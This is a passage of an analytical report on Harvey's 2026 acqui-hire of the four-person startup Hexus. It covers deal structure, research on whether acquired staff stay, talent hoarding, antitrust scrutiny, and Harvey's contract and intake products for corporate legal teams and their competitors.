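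## How buying a small team works, and whether the people stay

Harvey has kept the terms of the Hexus deal private, but lawyers and economists have studied many similar purchases. Their work shows what options a buyer has and how often the people leave.

### Why buy a company to get its engineers

In principle, Harvey could have offered jobs to the Hexus engineers without buying the company or paying its investors. Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012) pointed out that California does not enforce non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to leave for a competitor.

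In *Acqui-hiring*, Coyle and Polsky (2013) examined why buyers so often pay for a startup instead of just hiring its staff. They interviewed founders, venture capitalists, buyers and deal lawyers, and concluded that it is mainly because people in Silicon Valley disapprove of hiring away a startup's staff without buying the company, and those who do it risk informal punishment.

If all four Hexus engineers had resigned and joined Harvey, Hexus investors Pear VC and Liquid 2 Ventures would have been left with a stake in a company that had software and customers but nobody to look after them. The investors would have been unlikely to win in court, but they could have refused to fund the engineers' next startup and warned other investors. Harvey also depends on venture capital, and a reputation for hiring away startups' teams might have made it harder to raise more.

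Coyle and Polsky add that the structure of an acqui-hire lowers its cost, partly through tax. In the US, the money engineers receive for their shares is usually a capital gain, which is taxed at a lower rate than a signing bonus.

The buyer also needs the founder to agree to work for it, because an acqui-hire would be pointless if the founder sold the shares but refused to join. Many founders would hesitate to walk out on customers and colleagues, and a purchase gives them a more respectable way to leave. This probably mattered a good deal at Hexus, whose customers valued its support.

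Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, gives two reasons to hire a whole team. First, people who have worked together for years are often more productive as a group. Kim cites studies in which founding teams and teams of inventors did much worse for a long time after losing a member. Second, an outsider can't easily tell who did what in a small startup, so a buyer that picks one or two engineers may choose the wrong ones. Hiring everyone avoids this problem, although it may also bring in a weak colleague. Sawicki, in *Buying Teams*, likewise explains acqui-hires by the value of what a team produces together.

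Speed is a weaker reason to buy a team for a company that was already hiring as fast as Harvey. Experienced engineers take longer to find than most employees, though, so replacing four searches with one negotiation may have saved some weeks. Harvey would still have had to assess the engineers. *Engineering’s role in Mergers & Acquisitions*, a guide by an executive who has been on both sides of such deals, says buyers very commonly interview the staff in an acqui-hire.

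*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) summarizes another explanation from economists, that a large company may buy a startup to avoid bidding against it for engineers. When a large company tries to poach an engineer, the startup can make a counter-offer. Buying the startup removes that counter-offer, so the engineer may have to accept lower pay. This tactic works best on people with rare skills that few employers want. The Hexus engineers had widely useful skills, so employers other than Harvey and Hexus would have wanted them.

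### How the money is divided

A buyer usually pays for a small team in two parts. One is the price of the company, which goes first to its creditors, then to its investors, and last to the founders and employees who own ordinary shares. The other is retention grants, which are cash or shares that the buyer pays to acquired employees only if they stay.

Retention grants follow a vesting schedule, which sets when the promised money or shares belong to the employee. Kim describes three to four years as typical for shares in a startup acquisition, often with nothing vesting in the first year. If a $750,000 grant vests over four years, with the first quarter vesting after 12 months, an engineer who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, while one who leaves after 12 gets $187,500.

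The investors' share depends on their contract. Many very young startups raise money through a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", in which the investor pays now and receives shares or cash at a later financing or sale. In a common version, if somebody buys the startup before a later financing, the investor can either take the original money back or convert the SAFE into shares and receive a percentage of the price. Hexus may or may not have used SAFEs, so the following example is hypothetical, but it uses the reported sum of $1.6 million.

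A hypothetical startup has four employees and has raised $1.6 million on SAFEs, which would convert into 20% of the company, leaving the employees with 80%. The startup has no debts. A buyer is willing to spend $6 million in total and has to decide how much of that to pay for the company.

| Hypothetical $6 million purchase | $3 million for the company | $1 million for the company |
|---|---|---|
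| Investors | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| Staff, for their shares | $1.4 million | Nothing |
| Staff, in retention grants | $3 million | $5 million |
| Staff in total, if all four stay | $4.4 million | $5 million |

At a price of $3 million, converting would give the investors 20%, or $600,000. They do better by taking back their $1.6 million, which leaves $1.4 million for the staff's shares. At a price of $1 million, the investors take all of it and still lose $600,000. Converting pays more only if the price exceeds $8 million, because 20% of $8 million is $1.6 million. That is more than this buyer's whole budget, so the investors can't make a profit however the buyer splits that budget.

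The buyer spends $6 million either way, but the lower price moves $600,000 from the investors to the staff, including the founder who negotiates the sale. The founder ought to get a good price for the company's owners but, as a future employee of the buyer, gains from a low price and large grants. The buyer has no reason to object, because grants keep people at work and it gets back whatever they forfeit by leaving.

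This conflict arises in only part of the price range. Once the price reaches $1.6 million, the investors have their money back, and they get nothing more until it passes $8 million. Between those prices, the staff's total stays at $4.4 million, and they and the buyer disagree about how it should be paid. The buyer would rather promise grants, while the staff would rather have money for their shares, because it arrives at the sale, doesn't depend on staying and is usually taxed more lightly.

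The staff may also disagree among themselves. If the founder holds 70% of the staff's shares, they get $980,000 of the $1.4 million at the higher price. A later employee with 2% of those shares gets $28,000, and will probably care much more about the grant.

Coyle and Polsky found no settled custom for dividing the money, but predicted that it would become customary for investors to get their money back. In the example, the buyer would pay $1.6 million for the company and put the other $4.4 million into grants. Heavybit, a venture investor, writes in *The Acqui-Hire Is No Longer a Distress Sale* that most of the money used to reach founders through retention packages. It was describing failed startups, whose investors were in a poor position to ask for more.

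Nolan, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, considers the investors the injured party and wants courts to examine a startup board's decision more strictly. Nolan's model is *Revlon*, a Delaware case that requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price for its shareholders. The proposal would most help investors who have little say, such as holders of SAFEs, who normally have no vote until their SAFEs convert to stock. But a low price isn't always unfair. If a startup has three months of cash left and no other buyer, $1 million may be far more than its investors would get if it closed.

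Olto's payment for the software could also have left Hexus's investors better off, if it went to Hexus rather than Harvey. At the lower price in the example, an extra $600,000 from a software buyer would cover the investors' entire loss, at no cost to the company hiring the engineers.

### How often acquired staff leave

Retention grants exist because acquired employees often leave. The most detailed evidence comes from Kim, who used US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers and cover most private-sector jobs. Kim identified 3,700 high-tech startups under ten years old that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. About 230,000 of their employees moved to the buyers.

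Kim matched the acquired workers with people who had joined the same buyer in the same year through ordinary hiring and were similar in age, gender and previous earnings. Everyone in the comparison had held a job before. Comparing the acquired workers with the buyer's long-serving staff would have been misleading, because new employees leave more often in any company.

By the year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap then shrank. Kim's estimates range from 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the period and method.

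Kim's explanation is that most acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, don't choose their new employer. Founders and early investors decide whether to sell, and other employees may not hear about it until the deal is settled. Some end up at a company they would never have applied to. Those who dislike it tend to leave quickly, which would also explain why the gap shrinks.

To test this, Kim scored each company by where its earlier leavers had gone, from low if most had joined older firms to high if most had joined other startups. When a startup scored higher than its buyer, Kim called the pair mismatched. Mismatch made acquired workers considerably more likely to leave, but had almost no effect on ordinary hires who had made the same kind of move. This supports Kim's theory, since the ordinary hires knew what they were choosing.

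Buyers who wanted only the technology could have dismissed the staff, but mass dismissals are an unlikely explanation for the departures. The records don't show who resigned and who was fired, so some people may have been dismissed. However, Kim left out anyone who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters, and found that startups with patents, where technology was more likely to be the attraction, did not lose people faster.

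The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year on. Kim suspects they were waiting for a large part of their shares to vest. If so, share grants delay some departures without preventing them.

Ng and Stuart (2022) later found the same pattern in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, using a different dataset of more than 30 million résumés to study two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies. They also matched acquired employees with ordinary hires at the same buyer in the same year, and the acquired employees left at a much higher rate. The difference was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departures were most frequent in executive, technical and sales roles. These results are discouraging for a buyer that wants a founder and senior engineers.

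*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), the published version of the Census study, reports that the gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires was smaller if the workers had been at the startup for a long time, if its founders stayed together, or if the buyer ran the startup as a separate unit.

Nikolaus Seitz and Erik Lehmann studied 454 founders who joined Google or Meta through 241 acqui-hires. According to Bauhaus University Weimar's *New Publication in Small Business Economics* (2025), they highlight that individual founders are harder to keep than whole founding teams, and advise buyers to preserve co-founders' relative rank. Karim, Özdemir and Boyacıoğlu (2023), in *Acqui-hires*, found that founders were more likely to leave early when the way the buyer absorbed a team didn't suit the team's knowledge. For example, scattering a team's members across the buyer's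 departments is a mistake if the team knows how to do something disruptive.

### What the studies imply for Hexus

If each of the four Hexus engineers had a 34% chance of leaving by the year after the purchase, the chance of all four staying would be about 19%. At the 12% rate for ordinary hires, it would be about 60%. Both figures assume that the four decide independently, which colleagues often don't. The figures also depend on how closely the Hexus team resembles the teams in the study.

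Kim's sample differs from Hexus in some ways. It averages about 62 acquired workers per startup, and in a company that size most people have no say in a sale. In a company of four, each person is important enough to the deal that the buyer presumably has to persuade them. Kim's main analysis also leaves out founders and the earliest employees, which would exclude Pratap and perhaps Kunal Baweja, although Kim reports that including founders did not change the results.

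Harvey was also an unusually young buyer. At about three and a half years old, it still counted as a startup by Kim's definition. Kim's interviewees often complained about slow procedures at large companies, and an engineer from Hexus would probably find fewer such procedures at Harvey than at Google. But Harvey had more than 500 employees, so working there would still be very different from working at a company where four people decide everything.

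Other features of the deal make departures more likely. Harvey absorbed the team rather than keeping Hexus as a separate unit. The engineers gave up their product, and Katie Burke, Harvey's chief operating officer, expected them to move between parts of the business later. Harvey named Pratap but not co-founder Shambhavi Mahajan, so it is also unclear whether the founders stayed together.

Harvey had no experience of acquisitions either. Among companies in Kim's study that bought several startups, each earlier purchase was associated with a reduction of about 0.9 percentage points in departures from mismatched startups. The reduction becomes large only after many deals, so it is more relevant to Google than to a company on its second or third purchase.

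Buyers can make avoidable mistakes at the start. *Engineering's role in Mergers & Acquisitions* gives an executive's first-hand account of integrating a team whose engineers believed they had come to rescue the buyer's failing technology. The buyer's engineers had heard that the newcomers were happy to rewrite their software to fit the existing system. The negotiators had told each side what it wanted to hear, then left someone else to sort out the contradiction. Harvey avoided one common source of such conflict because it didn't have to merge Hexus's software with its own.

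Harvey hasn't disclosed any retention grants, whose size would help predict how long the four will stay. If it made grants with the usual one-year wait, the first part would vest in early 2027.

### Buying a team to keep it from rivals

A company may also buy a team to keep it from a competitor. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding, which they define as employing people who would be more productive elsewhere. They built a mathematical model to show when it is profitable.

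In their model, two rival companies could each buy a startup that competes with neither. If the startup's team suits a company well, that company gains more from buying the startup than the startup is worth on its own, so it always buys. If the team suits it badly, the company would lose money on the purchase. The first company to find the startup knows how well the team suits it, but not how well the team would suit its rival.

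Some invented numbers show why the first company might buy a team it has little use for. Suppose the startup costs $4 million and the team would raise the company's profits by only $3 million, a loss of $1 million. If the company declines and the rival turns out to suit the team well, the rival will buy it and become a stronger competitor, which will cost the first company $5 million. A 20% chance of losing $5 million is as bad as a certain loss of $1 million. If the chance is higher than 20%, the company should buy the team. The general rule is:

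minimum chance that the rival suits the team = (price − gain from the team) ÷ (loss if the rival gets it)

Hoarding is therefore profitable when startups are cheap and a rival could do a lot of damage with the team. It can also harm customers, who lose the startup's product and gain little from a buyer that makes poor use of the team. But Benkert and colleagues find that a ban on acqui-hires would not always help customers. When good matches are rare, the risk from a rival is too small to justify hoarding, so only companies that suit the team buy. When good matches are common, most purchases are useful anyway. A ban is most likely to help when good matches are neither rare nor common.

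In a version of the model with a recession, companies that hoard employees hire more people at first and may then dismiss more of them. A company that takes on a team only to keep it from a rival has no reason to continue paying its members once it believes the rival has lost interest.

In this model, technology differs from people because its owner can sell or license it. Benkert and colleagues show that the chance to resell a startup's technology to a rival makes hoarding the startup's people cheaper, and so more likely. A sale to a company in another industry would have a similar effect. If the buyer in the example recovers $500,000 by selling the software, its loss on the purchase halves and the 20% threshold falls to 10%.

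At first sight, Hexus fits the theory well. It didn't compete with Harvey, its software went to another company, and it was small, young and not widely known, like the startups the model describes. Benkert and colleagues cite a study in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, examined smaller purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft between 2010 and 2019. About 65% cost less than $25 million, and more than half involved startups with fewer than ten employees.

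The theory depends on how much a company would lose if a rival got the team, and for Hexus this loss was probably tiny. The four engineers were new to legal software, and a rival that missed them could hire others with similar skills. In the example, if losing the team to a rival would cost the company only $100,000, accepting a $1 million loss to prevent that would not be justified, even if the rival were certain to hire the team.

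Harvey's market doesn't fit the hoarding explanation well either. Benkert and colleagues find that hoarding disappears as the number of competitors grows large, though it can be more common with three companies than with two. Harvey has many competitors, and keeping four engineers away from one of them would leave the others free to hire similar engineers.

There is also no public sign that another legal AI company wanted to buy Hexus. Harvey had work for the engineers and was recruiting others like them in several cities, so it most likely bought the team to do that work. Talent hoarding is a more plausible motive when a few companies are competing for a few dozen leading AI researchers who are hard to replace.

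### Whether competition authorities look at deals this small

In January 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador warned that acqui-hires, in which a company buys a smaller firm solely for its staff, might be harming competition. He called the practice "buy and kill but for the skill", according to Analysis Group's *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*. In February, US senators wrote to the FTC and the Department of Justice asking for closer scrutiny. McKee and Alhorr (2026), in *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, report that the letter prompted the American Bar Association to hold a session in May on whether the law has a gap.

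Most of this concern is about much larger deals, especially reverse acqui-hires. In a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer hires a startup's key people and pays to license its technology, but leaves the company in place. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup Groq. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion, officially for a licence, and reportedly hired Groq's founder, its president and about 80% of its engineers. The institute cites legal scholars who regard the licence fee as really a way to pay Groq's investors. That is some support for Coyle and Polsky, since a buyer may feel obliged to pay a startup's backers even when it doesn't want the company.

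Such deals matter to the authorities because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions before completing them. The Progressive Policy Institute puts the threshold at roughly $134 million for 2026. Companies that license a startup's technology and hire its staff argue that they have no acquisition to report. Fridman (2026), in a University of Chicago law review, disagrees because the buyer acquires the startup's most valuable assets, its business information and know-how. British regulators took a similar view when Microsoft hired staff from the AI startup Inflection. Benkert and colleagues note that the regulators investigated the hiring and treated it as a merger.

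The Hexus deal was almost certainly far below the US threshold of $134 million. To reach it, Harvey would have had to pay about 84 times what Hexus had reportedly raised, or $33.5 million for each engineer. Fridman suggests that regulators judge a deal by its value, the number of people who move and how much the startup changes afterwards. Adopting this test would probably make no difference here because, although Hexus changed completely, the deal involved only four engineers and the price was probably modest.

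US authorities can challenge an acquisition of any size, even one below the threshold, if it may substantially reduce competition. The FTC has looked at small purchases before, in its study of the five technology companies. But the authorities would need a theory of harm, which is hard to find here because Harvey and Hexus had different products and different customers. Meador's phrase doesn't fit either, because Olto kept the Hexus software running.

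Experts disagree about how strictly regulators should treat even larger deals. PYMNTS's *Acquihires* (2025), written for regulators, argues for closer scrutiny in AI because elite technical teams are scarce. Truth on the Market's *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* likens the alarm over acquihires to earlier alarms over "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a startup to shut down a future competitor. Benkert and colleagues, whose theory gives regulators one of their better reasons to worry, leave the question open. Regulators would have to know how well a team suited its buyer and how well it might have suited a rival, and the researchers doubt that regulators can find that out.

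## The work for corporate legal departments

Harvey put the Hexus engineers on its products for in-house legal teams. In January it called their arrival "an opportunity to meaningfully accelerate" that work. According to a TechCrunch report summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Pratap would lead engineering for these products. Harvey did not give Pratap a title.

Weinberg and Pereyra (2026) explain in *How Harvey is Helping Law Firms and Companies Collaborate at Scale* that Harvey started with law firms because a small startup has to focus, and that it built security and data protection first. In-house lawyers need these too, but much of their daily work is different.

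### How the work differs from a law firm's

A law firm usually works on matters a client has decided are worth paying for, such as a lawsuit or a merger. An in-house team has one client, its employer, and most of its requests come from colleagues who aren't lawyers. For example, a salesperson may want a customer's contract approved by the end of the quarter, or a manager may ask whether a supplier can raise its prices. These requests arrive by email, by chat and in person, often without the facts the lawyer needs.

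Much of the work of corporate legal departments concerns routine contracts. Harvey (2026) says they handle hundreds of contracts a month, across dozens of types. To handle them consistently, a team writes a playbook, a set of rules on which terms the company prefers, which it will accept if the other side objects, and which need a senior lawyer's approval. Harvey says the in-house teams it meets complain that their playbooks go out of date and that useful information gets lost in signed contracts.

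The lawyers also depend on other departments' systems. Purchasing may keep supplier records in one program, sales may keep customer records in another, and finance may keep invoices in a third. After a lawyer approves a contract by email, someone still has to enter the result in the right system.

A law firm that bills by the hour loses two hours of fees when it cuts a three-hour review to one hour, unless it changes how it charges. An in-house team doesn't bill for its work, so it can use the time it saves without losing fees. If it saves 20 minutes on each of 300 contracts a month, it gains 100 hours, more than half of one lawyer's working month. But the department has to pay for the software from its own budget, and Taylor (2026), in *Harvey’s answer to growing in-house legal demand*, describes in-house teams as facing more work with tighter budgets.

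### One confidentiality agreement, from request to signature

Suppose a washing machine maker wants to see a supplier's design for a new motor. The supplier won't send the drawings until the company signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). A purchasing manager receives the supplier's four-page form on Monday and wants the drawings by Friday. The form would bind the company for seven years. Under its playbook, the company prefers three years, but a lawyer can agree to five.

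Without special software, the manager emails a lawyer, who writes back to ask who will see the drawings. The lawyer reads the form, checks the playbook, changes seven years to three and returns the form to the manager, who sends it on. The supplier proposes five, the lawyer agrees, a director signs, and someone saves the file in a folder. Waiting for replies could easily take the rest of the week, even if the reading takes only 20 minutes.

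Harvey announced two products in 2026 that cover much of this process. Contract Intelligence reviews and tracks contracts, and Intake collects requests from the rest of the company. The table draws on Harvey's announcement, its help page *Contract Intelligence*, and, for Intake, LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026).

| Step | In the example | Harvey's documented feature | Covered? |
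|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager sends the form | Intake accepts requests in tools employees already use | Yes |
| Missing facts | Who will see the drawings? | Intake gathers context | Yes |
| Assignment | The form goes to a contracts lawyer | Contract Intelligence has a queue and assigns reviewers | Yes |
| First review | Seven years breaks the playbook's rule | An agent checks the form against the playbook and the company's signed contracts | Yes |
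| Decision | The lawyer offers three years | Intake brings in a lawyer when a request needs review | Partly, since the lawyer decides |
| Negotiation | The two sides settle on five years | Contract Intelligence finds fallback terms and past wording | Partly |
| Signature | A director signs | Not described for either product | No |
| Afterwards | The company must keep the secret for five years | Contract Intelligence tracks obligations and dates, and updates the playbook | Yes |

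An agent here is an AI program that carries out several steps without waiting for an instruction at each one. The first review runs in the background, so the lawyer can open the form and find the seven-year term already flagged. If the supplier's form had asked for three years, the company might have accepted it with little or no review by a lawyer. Harvey says the customers helping to design the product are shaping which decisions the software makes and which it passes to a person.

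For the negotiation, Harvey also has Shared Spaces, which its competitor GC AI describes as a way to share documents with outside partners. A supplier unfamiliar with Harvey will probably still want the form by email.

The most ambitious feature, according to Harvey, automatically updates the playbook with every signed contract. This would fix the problem of outdated rules, but it could also turn a one-time concession into a standard term. Suppose only one supplier makes the right motor, and the lawyer reluctantly accepts its seven-year term. If the software records seven years as acceptable, it may recommend the same concession for suppliers with much less bargaining power. A lawyer would want to approve each change to the playbook, or at least mark some contracts as exceptions. Harvey doesn't say in its announcement whether the product allows this.

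There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. The only user quoted in the announcement is John LaBarre, Harvey's own general counsel, who says it saves "hours on every single contract". But a short confidentiality agreement shouldn't take hours even without the system.

### What Harvey released in 2026

Harvey was working on company contracts at least 17 months before it bought Hexus. In August 2024, it announced that customers of Icertis, which sells contract management software, could use Harvey's models within that software (Harvey, 2024). The models extracted key terms, compared them with a playbook and assessed how risky each contract was and how much review it needed. This is similar to the first review in Contract Intelligence.

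In the first months of 2026, Harvey produced more marketing for in-house legal teams than new software designed for them. It held a fully booked event for in-house leaders in London on 24 February and published a guide to the return these teams could expect from legal AI. In March it released Agent Builder, which lets lawyers make their own agents without writing code, and a connection to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Law firms can use both products too.

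On 16 March Harvey (2026) also formed an advisory board of six senior in-house lawyers, from HSBC, MongoDB, Koch, Dentsu, NBCUniversal and Bridgewater, to advise on what it should build next. HSBC is also a customer. Its chief legal officer, Bob Hoyt, said in HSBC's announcement that Harvey would let the bank's lawyers spend more time on strategic work, but he gave no measured results.

On May 20 Harvey announced Command Center, which shows a legal team how its members use Harvey, and on May 21 it announced Contract Intelligence. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Announces Contract Intelligence for Inhouse* (2026) reported that early access had a waiting list and that general release was planned for the third quarter. It is unclear whether Harvey met that date. In June it added the Connector Library, which links Harvey to a customer's other systems. This matters a lot to teams whose contract and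 supplier records are spread across several programs.

Intake followed in mid-October, with early access due to open that month. It lets employees track their requests without a paid Harvey seat. Under Harvey's usual pricing, a company with 12 lawyers and 5,000 other employees would have to buy thousands of seats or leave most of the people who send requests without access.

Intake also introduces Harvey to employees who aren't lawyers. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, argues that law connects every other function of a business, and that Harvey understood early how useful this position could be to an AI company. If purchasing and sales staff send their requests through Harvey every week, the legal department will find it harder to switch to another product.

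In November, Harvey announced a partnership with Consilio, a legal services company. *Legal tech giants join forces to expand firm, legal team capabilities* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the partnership is meant to help law firms and corporate departments with their workflows and give them access to specialist lawyers.

### How many companies use it

Weinberg and Pereyra said on 13 March 2026 that Harvey served more than 500 in-house teams, though law firms were still its largest customer group. By October the company claimed more than 1,600. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) gives the September total for all customers.

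| 2026 | In-house teams | All customers | Corporate share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | over 1,000 | 41% |
| March | over 500 | over 1,000 | – |
| June | – | over 1,500 | 42% |
| September | – | over 3,000 | – |
| October | over 1,600 | – | – |

All of these figures come from Harvey or its chief executive. Weinberg gave the revenue shares in interviews, and the June customer total appears in a Harvey job advertisement, *Legal Engineering Manager, In-House (Litigation/Regulatory)*.

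Harvey's corporate business was growing at about the same pace as the rest of the company. The number of in-house teams roughly tripled in seven months, and the total number of customers also roughly tripled between March and September. In-house teams made up about half of Harvey's customers in both the spring and the autumn, and their share of revenue rose by one percentage point between January and June.

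The counts are rough, and Harvey doesn't define an "in-house team". A large group with separate legal departments in two countries could count as one team or two. The jump from 1,500 customers in June to 3,000 in September is suspiciously steep. The advertisement may have used an old figure, or the later total may include customers of companies that Harvey bought during the year.

Ambrogi reports that Harvey served 20% of the Fortune 500, or about 100 companies, and half of the Fortune 10. Most of the 1,600 teams must therefore be at companies that are smaller or based outside the US, and some of these teams probably have only a handful of lawyers. For a team of that size, price matters more and a long installation is harder to justify.

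### The competition for these customers

Legora, a Swedish company, is the rival most like Harvey. It also began with law firms, and it announced its own product called Intake within a day of Harvey's. When an employee mentions Legora in the workplace chat program Slack, the software asks for missing information, writes a first draft from the legal team's playbook and sends it to a lawyer to check. Legora's version was already live in October, when Harvey was opening early access. According to LawFuel, companies made up about half of Legora's UK clients, and use by in-house teams was growing more than three times as fast as use by law firms.

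Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* puts Legora's valuation at $5.55 billion in March 2026, about half of Harvey's at the time. The same analysis puts Thomson Reuters' yearly revenue at $7.7 billion, though most of that is unrelated to AI assistants. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a large database of cases and statutes, and sells the AI assistant CoCounsel alongside it, so a legal department that already pays for Westlaw can add AI without finding a new supplier.

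Other companies started with contracts and added AI later. Ironclad, which manages contracts from draft to renewal, has more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue, and LegalOn, which reviews contracts, has over 7,000 paying customers, according to YesPress' *AI Legal Tech Players Compared* (2026). LegalOn has more than twice as many customers as Harvey, although they may be much smaller. Blockchain News reports that Ironclad added generative AI for contract review in April, a month before Harvey announced Contract Intelligence. Harvey now also competes somewhat with Icertis, its partner since 2024.

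LawVu builds only for in-house teams. LawVu's *The AI-powered legal operating system for in-house legal teams* advertises requests, contracts, legal matters and bills from outside law firms in one place. Harvey's descriptions of Contract Intelligence and Intake don't mention those bills, which are often among a legal department's largest costs. But Harvey can offer a company a shared workspace with its law firm if the firm already uses Harvey. Most of the hundred largest US firms are Harvey customers, which gives it an advantage that a purely in-house product can't easily match.

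The AI laboratories may be the harder competitors, because they also supply Harvey. Anthropic has a legal plugin for its assistant Claude that reviews documents, flags risks and sorts confidentiality agreements by how much attention they need. According to Sacra's *Anthropic legal plugin pressures Harvey*, the plugin overlaps with Harvey's simpler tasks but not yet with the deeper work Harvey sells to large customers. The washing-machine company's form is one of those simpler tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT also competes for the same budgets, while Harvey drafts documents with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, as OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes.

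Amazon entered the legal tech market in July. The Lawxy Times' *Amazon Enters Legal Tech Market With AI-Powered Tool* (2026) reports that Amazon Quick for Legal works with Slack, Box and Zoom and can set up an agent to review contracts. The Lawxy Times belongs to a company that also sells legal AI.

General tools hurt Harvey most on price. In Sacra's *Healthcare company associate GC on where legal AI products break down*, an in-house lawyer who had compared several products said the team paid $30 per person a month for ChatGPT and could do almost everything with the tools it had. The lawyer said of Harvey and similar products, "I can't say with a straight face that this is worth the money". For ten people, ChatGPT would cost $300 a month at that price, while Harvey would cost $2,880 to $5,000, based on the range of $288 to $500 per person that LEGALFLY took from Harvey's own calculator.

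This is one lawyer's opinion, and companies such as HSBC evidently disagreed. But the lawyer also said in the interview that general chatbots didn't provide a contract system that could read a team's own documents and build a working playbook from them. Contract Intelligence attempts to do roughly that, so Harvey seems to have chosen the right problem.

### What the Hexus team has contributed

No public record seems to credit any later work to Sakshi Pratap, Kunal Baweja or the two engineers in India. Harvey's announcements of Contract Intelligence and its advisory board don't mention them. This is weak evidence that they did little, because software companies seldom name the engineers behind a feature, and Harvey published those posts under the name "Harvey Team".

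The figure of 500 in-house teams can't show the Hexus team's effect either. Harvey published it 51 days after announcing the deal, and the two engineers in India weren't due to start until February. Large companies often take months to choose software and check its security, so many of the customers in the March count must have begun talking to Harvey before the Hexus team arrived.

Later growth has too many other possible causes to be attributed to the acquisition. Harvey had a new team selling only to in-house legal departments. The team's manager, Kelly Kriegshauser, said in an undated interview with Harvey that the company had historically focused more on law firms. In March, Harvey raised money partly to hire more legal engineers, who work with customers to set up the software. By June it was advertising for a manager of these engineers for in-house customers, at $315,000 to $385,000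 a year. Demand was also rising across the market. Weinberg and Pereyra cite an industry survey in which 85% of legal departments had staff or other resources dedicated to AI.

Legora didn't buy Hexus, yet its in-house business grew much faster than its law-firm business, while Harvey's two businesses grew at about the same rate. The companies differ in too many ways for this to prove that Harvey's purchase failed, but it does show that a company's corporate business can grow rapidly without the Hexus engineers.

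Any effect of the acquisition would be easier to see in Harvey's products than in its customer count. The four people from Hexus were less than 1% of Harvey's staff, but they may have been a large part of one project. If they joined ten engineers building Contract Intelligence, they would have made up more than a quarter of the group. Harvey announced that product four months after the deal, which was long enough for experienced engineers to have built important parts of it. Intake came nine months after the deal, which gave them more time to contribute.

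It is unknown whether they worked on either. Pratap was not the only person leading engineering for large customers. Harvey's *Abhishek Verma*, an undated staff profile, says Verma manages the Enterprise team, which builds the software for legal matters, connections to other systems and administrators' controls. Harvey would have to compare its release dates with its schedule from before January to show that the Hexus team accelerated anything, and it has not published that schedule.

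Some of the Hexus team's skills fit this work. Hexus's browser extension had to run on top of other companies' software, and Intake has to collect requests from programs Harvey doesn't control. Hexus also built an editor for people who can't program, and lawyers who write playbook rules need something similar. These are inferences from what the two companies built, and Harvey hasn't confirmed them.

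A more popular inference is that demo software helps Harvey teach new customers. Sacra's *Harvey Expands via Targeted Acquisitions* argues that corporate teams need training as well as AI, and that Hexus's guides and walkthroughs would help Harvey provide it. These teams do need training, since a purchasing manager who doesn't know how to submit a contract will go back to emailing the lawyer. But Olto owns the Hexus software, and Harvey already had its own training service, Harvey Academy, by February. The engineers could have built new guides for Harvey, but there is no sign that they did. Intake may also reduce the need for guides, because employees can send requests from a program they already know.

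## Harvey's three later acquisitions of 2026

Harvey bought three more companies in the eight months after acquiring Hexus: Lume in March 2026, Benchmark in July and Guardrails AI in September. As of early December, there is no sign of a fifth purchase. The November deal with Consilio that Taylor reported is a partnership.

### Lume

Lume made software for moving a customer's data from one system to another. Companies that sell business software often have to do this before a new customer can start, because the customer's existing records use different field names and formats. The old system may label a supplier's name "VEND_NM" and write a date as 03/04/26, while the new system expects "supplier name" and 3 April 2026. Somebody has to work out which fields match and write code to convert the data. Lume used AI for both jobs (Legal IT Insider, *Harvey acquires data integration startup Lume*,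 2026).

Lume's three founders started the company in January 2023 and released a product two months later, according to EMEA Tribune's *General Catalyst and Khosla Ventures back data mapping startup Lume*. They raised $4.2 million in a seed round. Co-founder Nicholas Machado said Lume had dozens of customers, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, but wouldn't name any, so the size of the business is hard to judge. Legal IT Insider reported that Lume had five employees at the time of the sale.

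Harvey hired only two people from Lume, co-founders Robert Ross and Nebyou Zewde, and Machado did not join. Ross went to the product organisation and Zewde to engineering. Lume would cease to operate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Does 2nd Acquihire, This Time With Lume*. Hexus's customers could continue with Olto, but neither Harvey nor Lume seems to have announced a similar arrangement for Lume's customers. Latham & Watkins' suggestion that the two deals would bring Harvey customers therefore looks doubtful for Lume as well.

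Chief technology officer Siva Gurumurthy called Lume Harvey's second acquisition of the year "focused on talent" and said the team would help with "Forward Deployed" work, in which engineers set up the software alongside the customer (Harvey, 2026). Harvey explained its choice of this team better than it explained its choice of the Hexus team. A legal department with supplier records in one program and contracts in another needs someone to connect the two, and Ross and Zewde had spent three years on that problem. Harvey's Connector Library, which dates from June, makes such connections, but Harvey hasn't said whether Ross or Zewde worked on it.

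### Benchmark

Benchmark sold software to asset managers, firms that invest other people's money. Alec Dunn and Connor Janson founded it in New York in 2022, and the startup programme Y Combinator backed it the following winter. Dunn had spent six years at Related Companies, a property firm, and Janson had worked at the technology companies Fast and Square, according to The Global Legal Post's *Harvey acquires US investment firm-focused AI platform Benchmark*.

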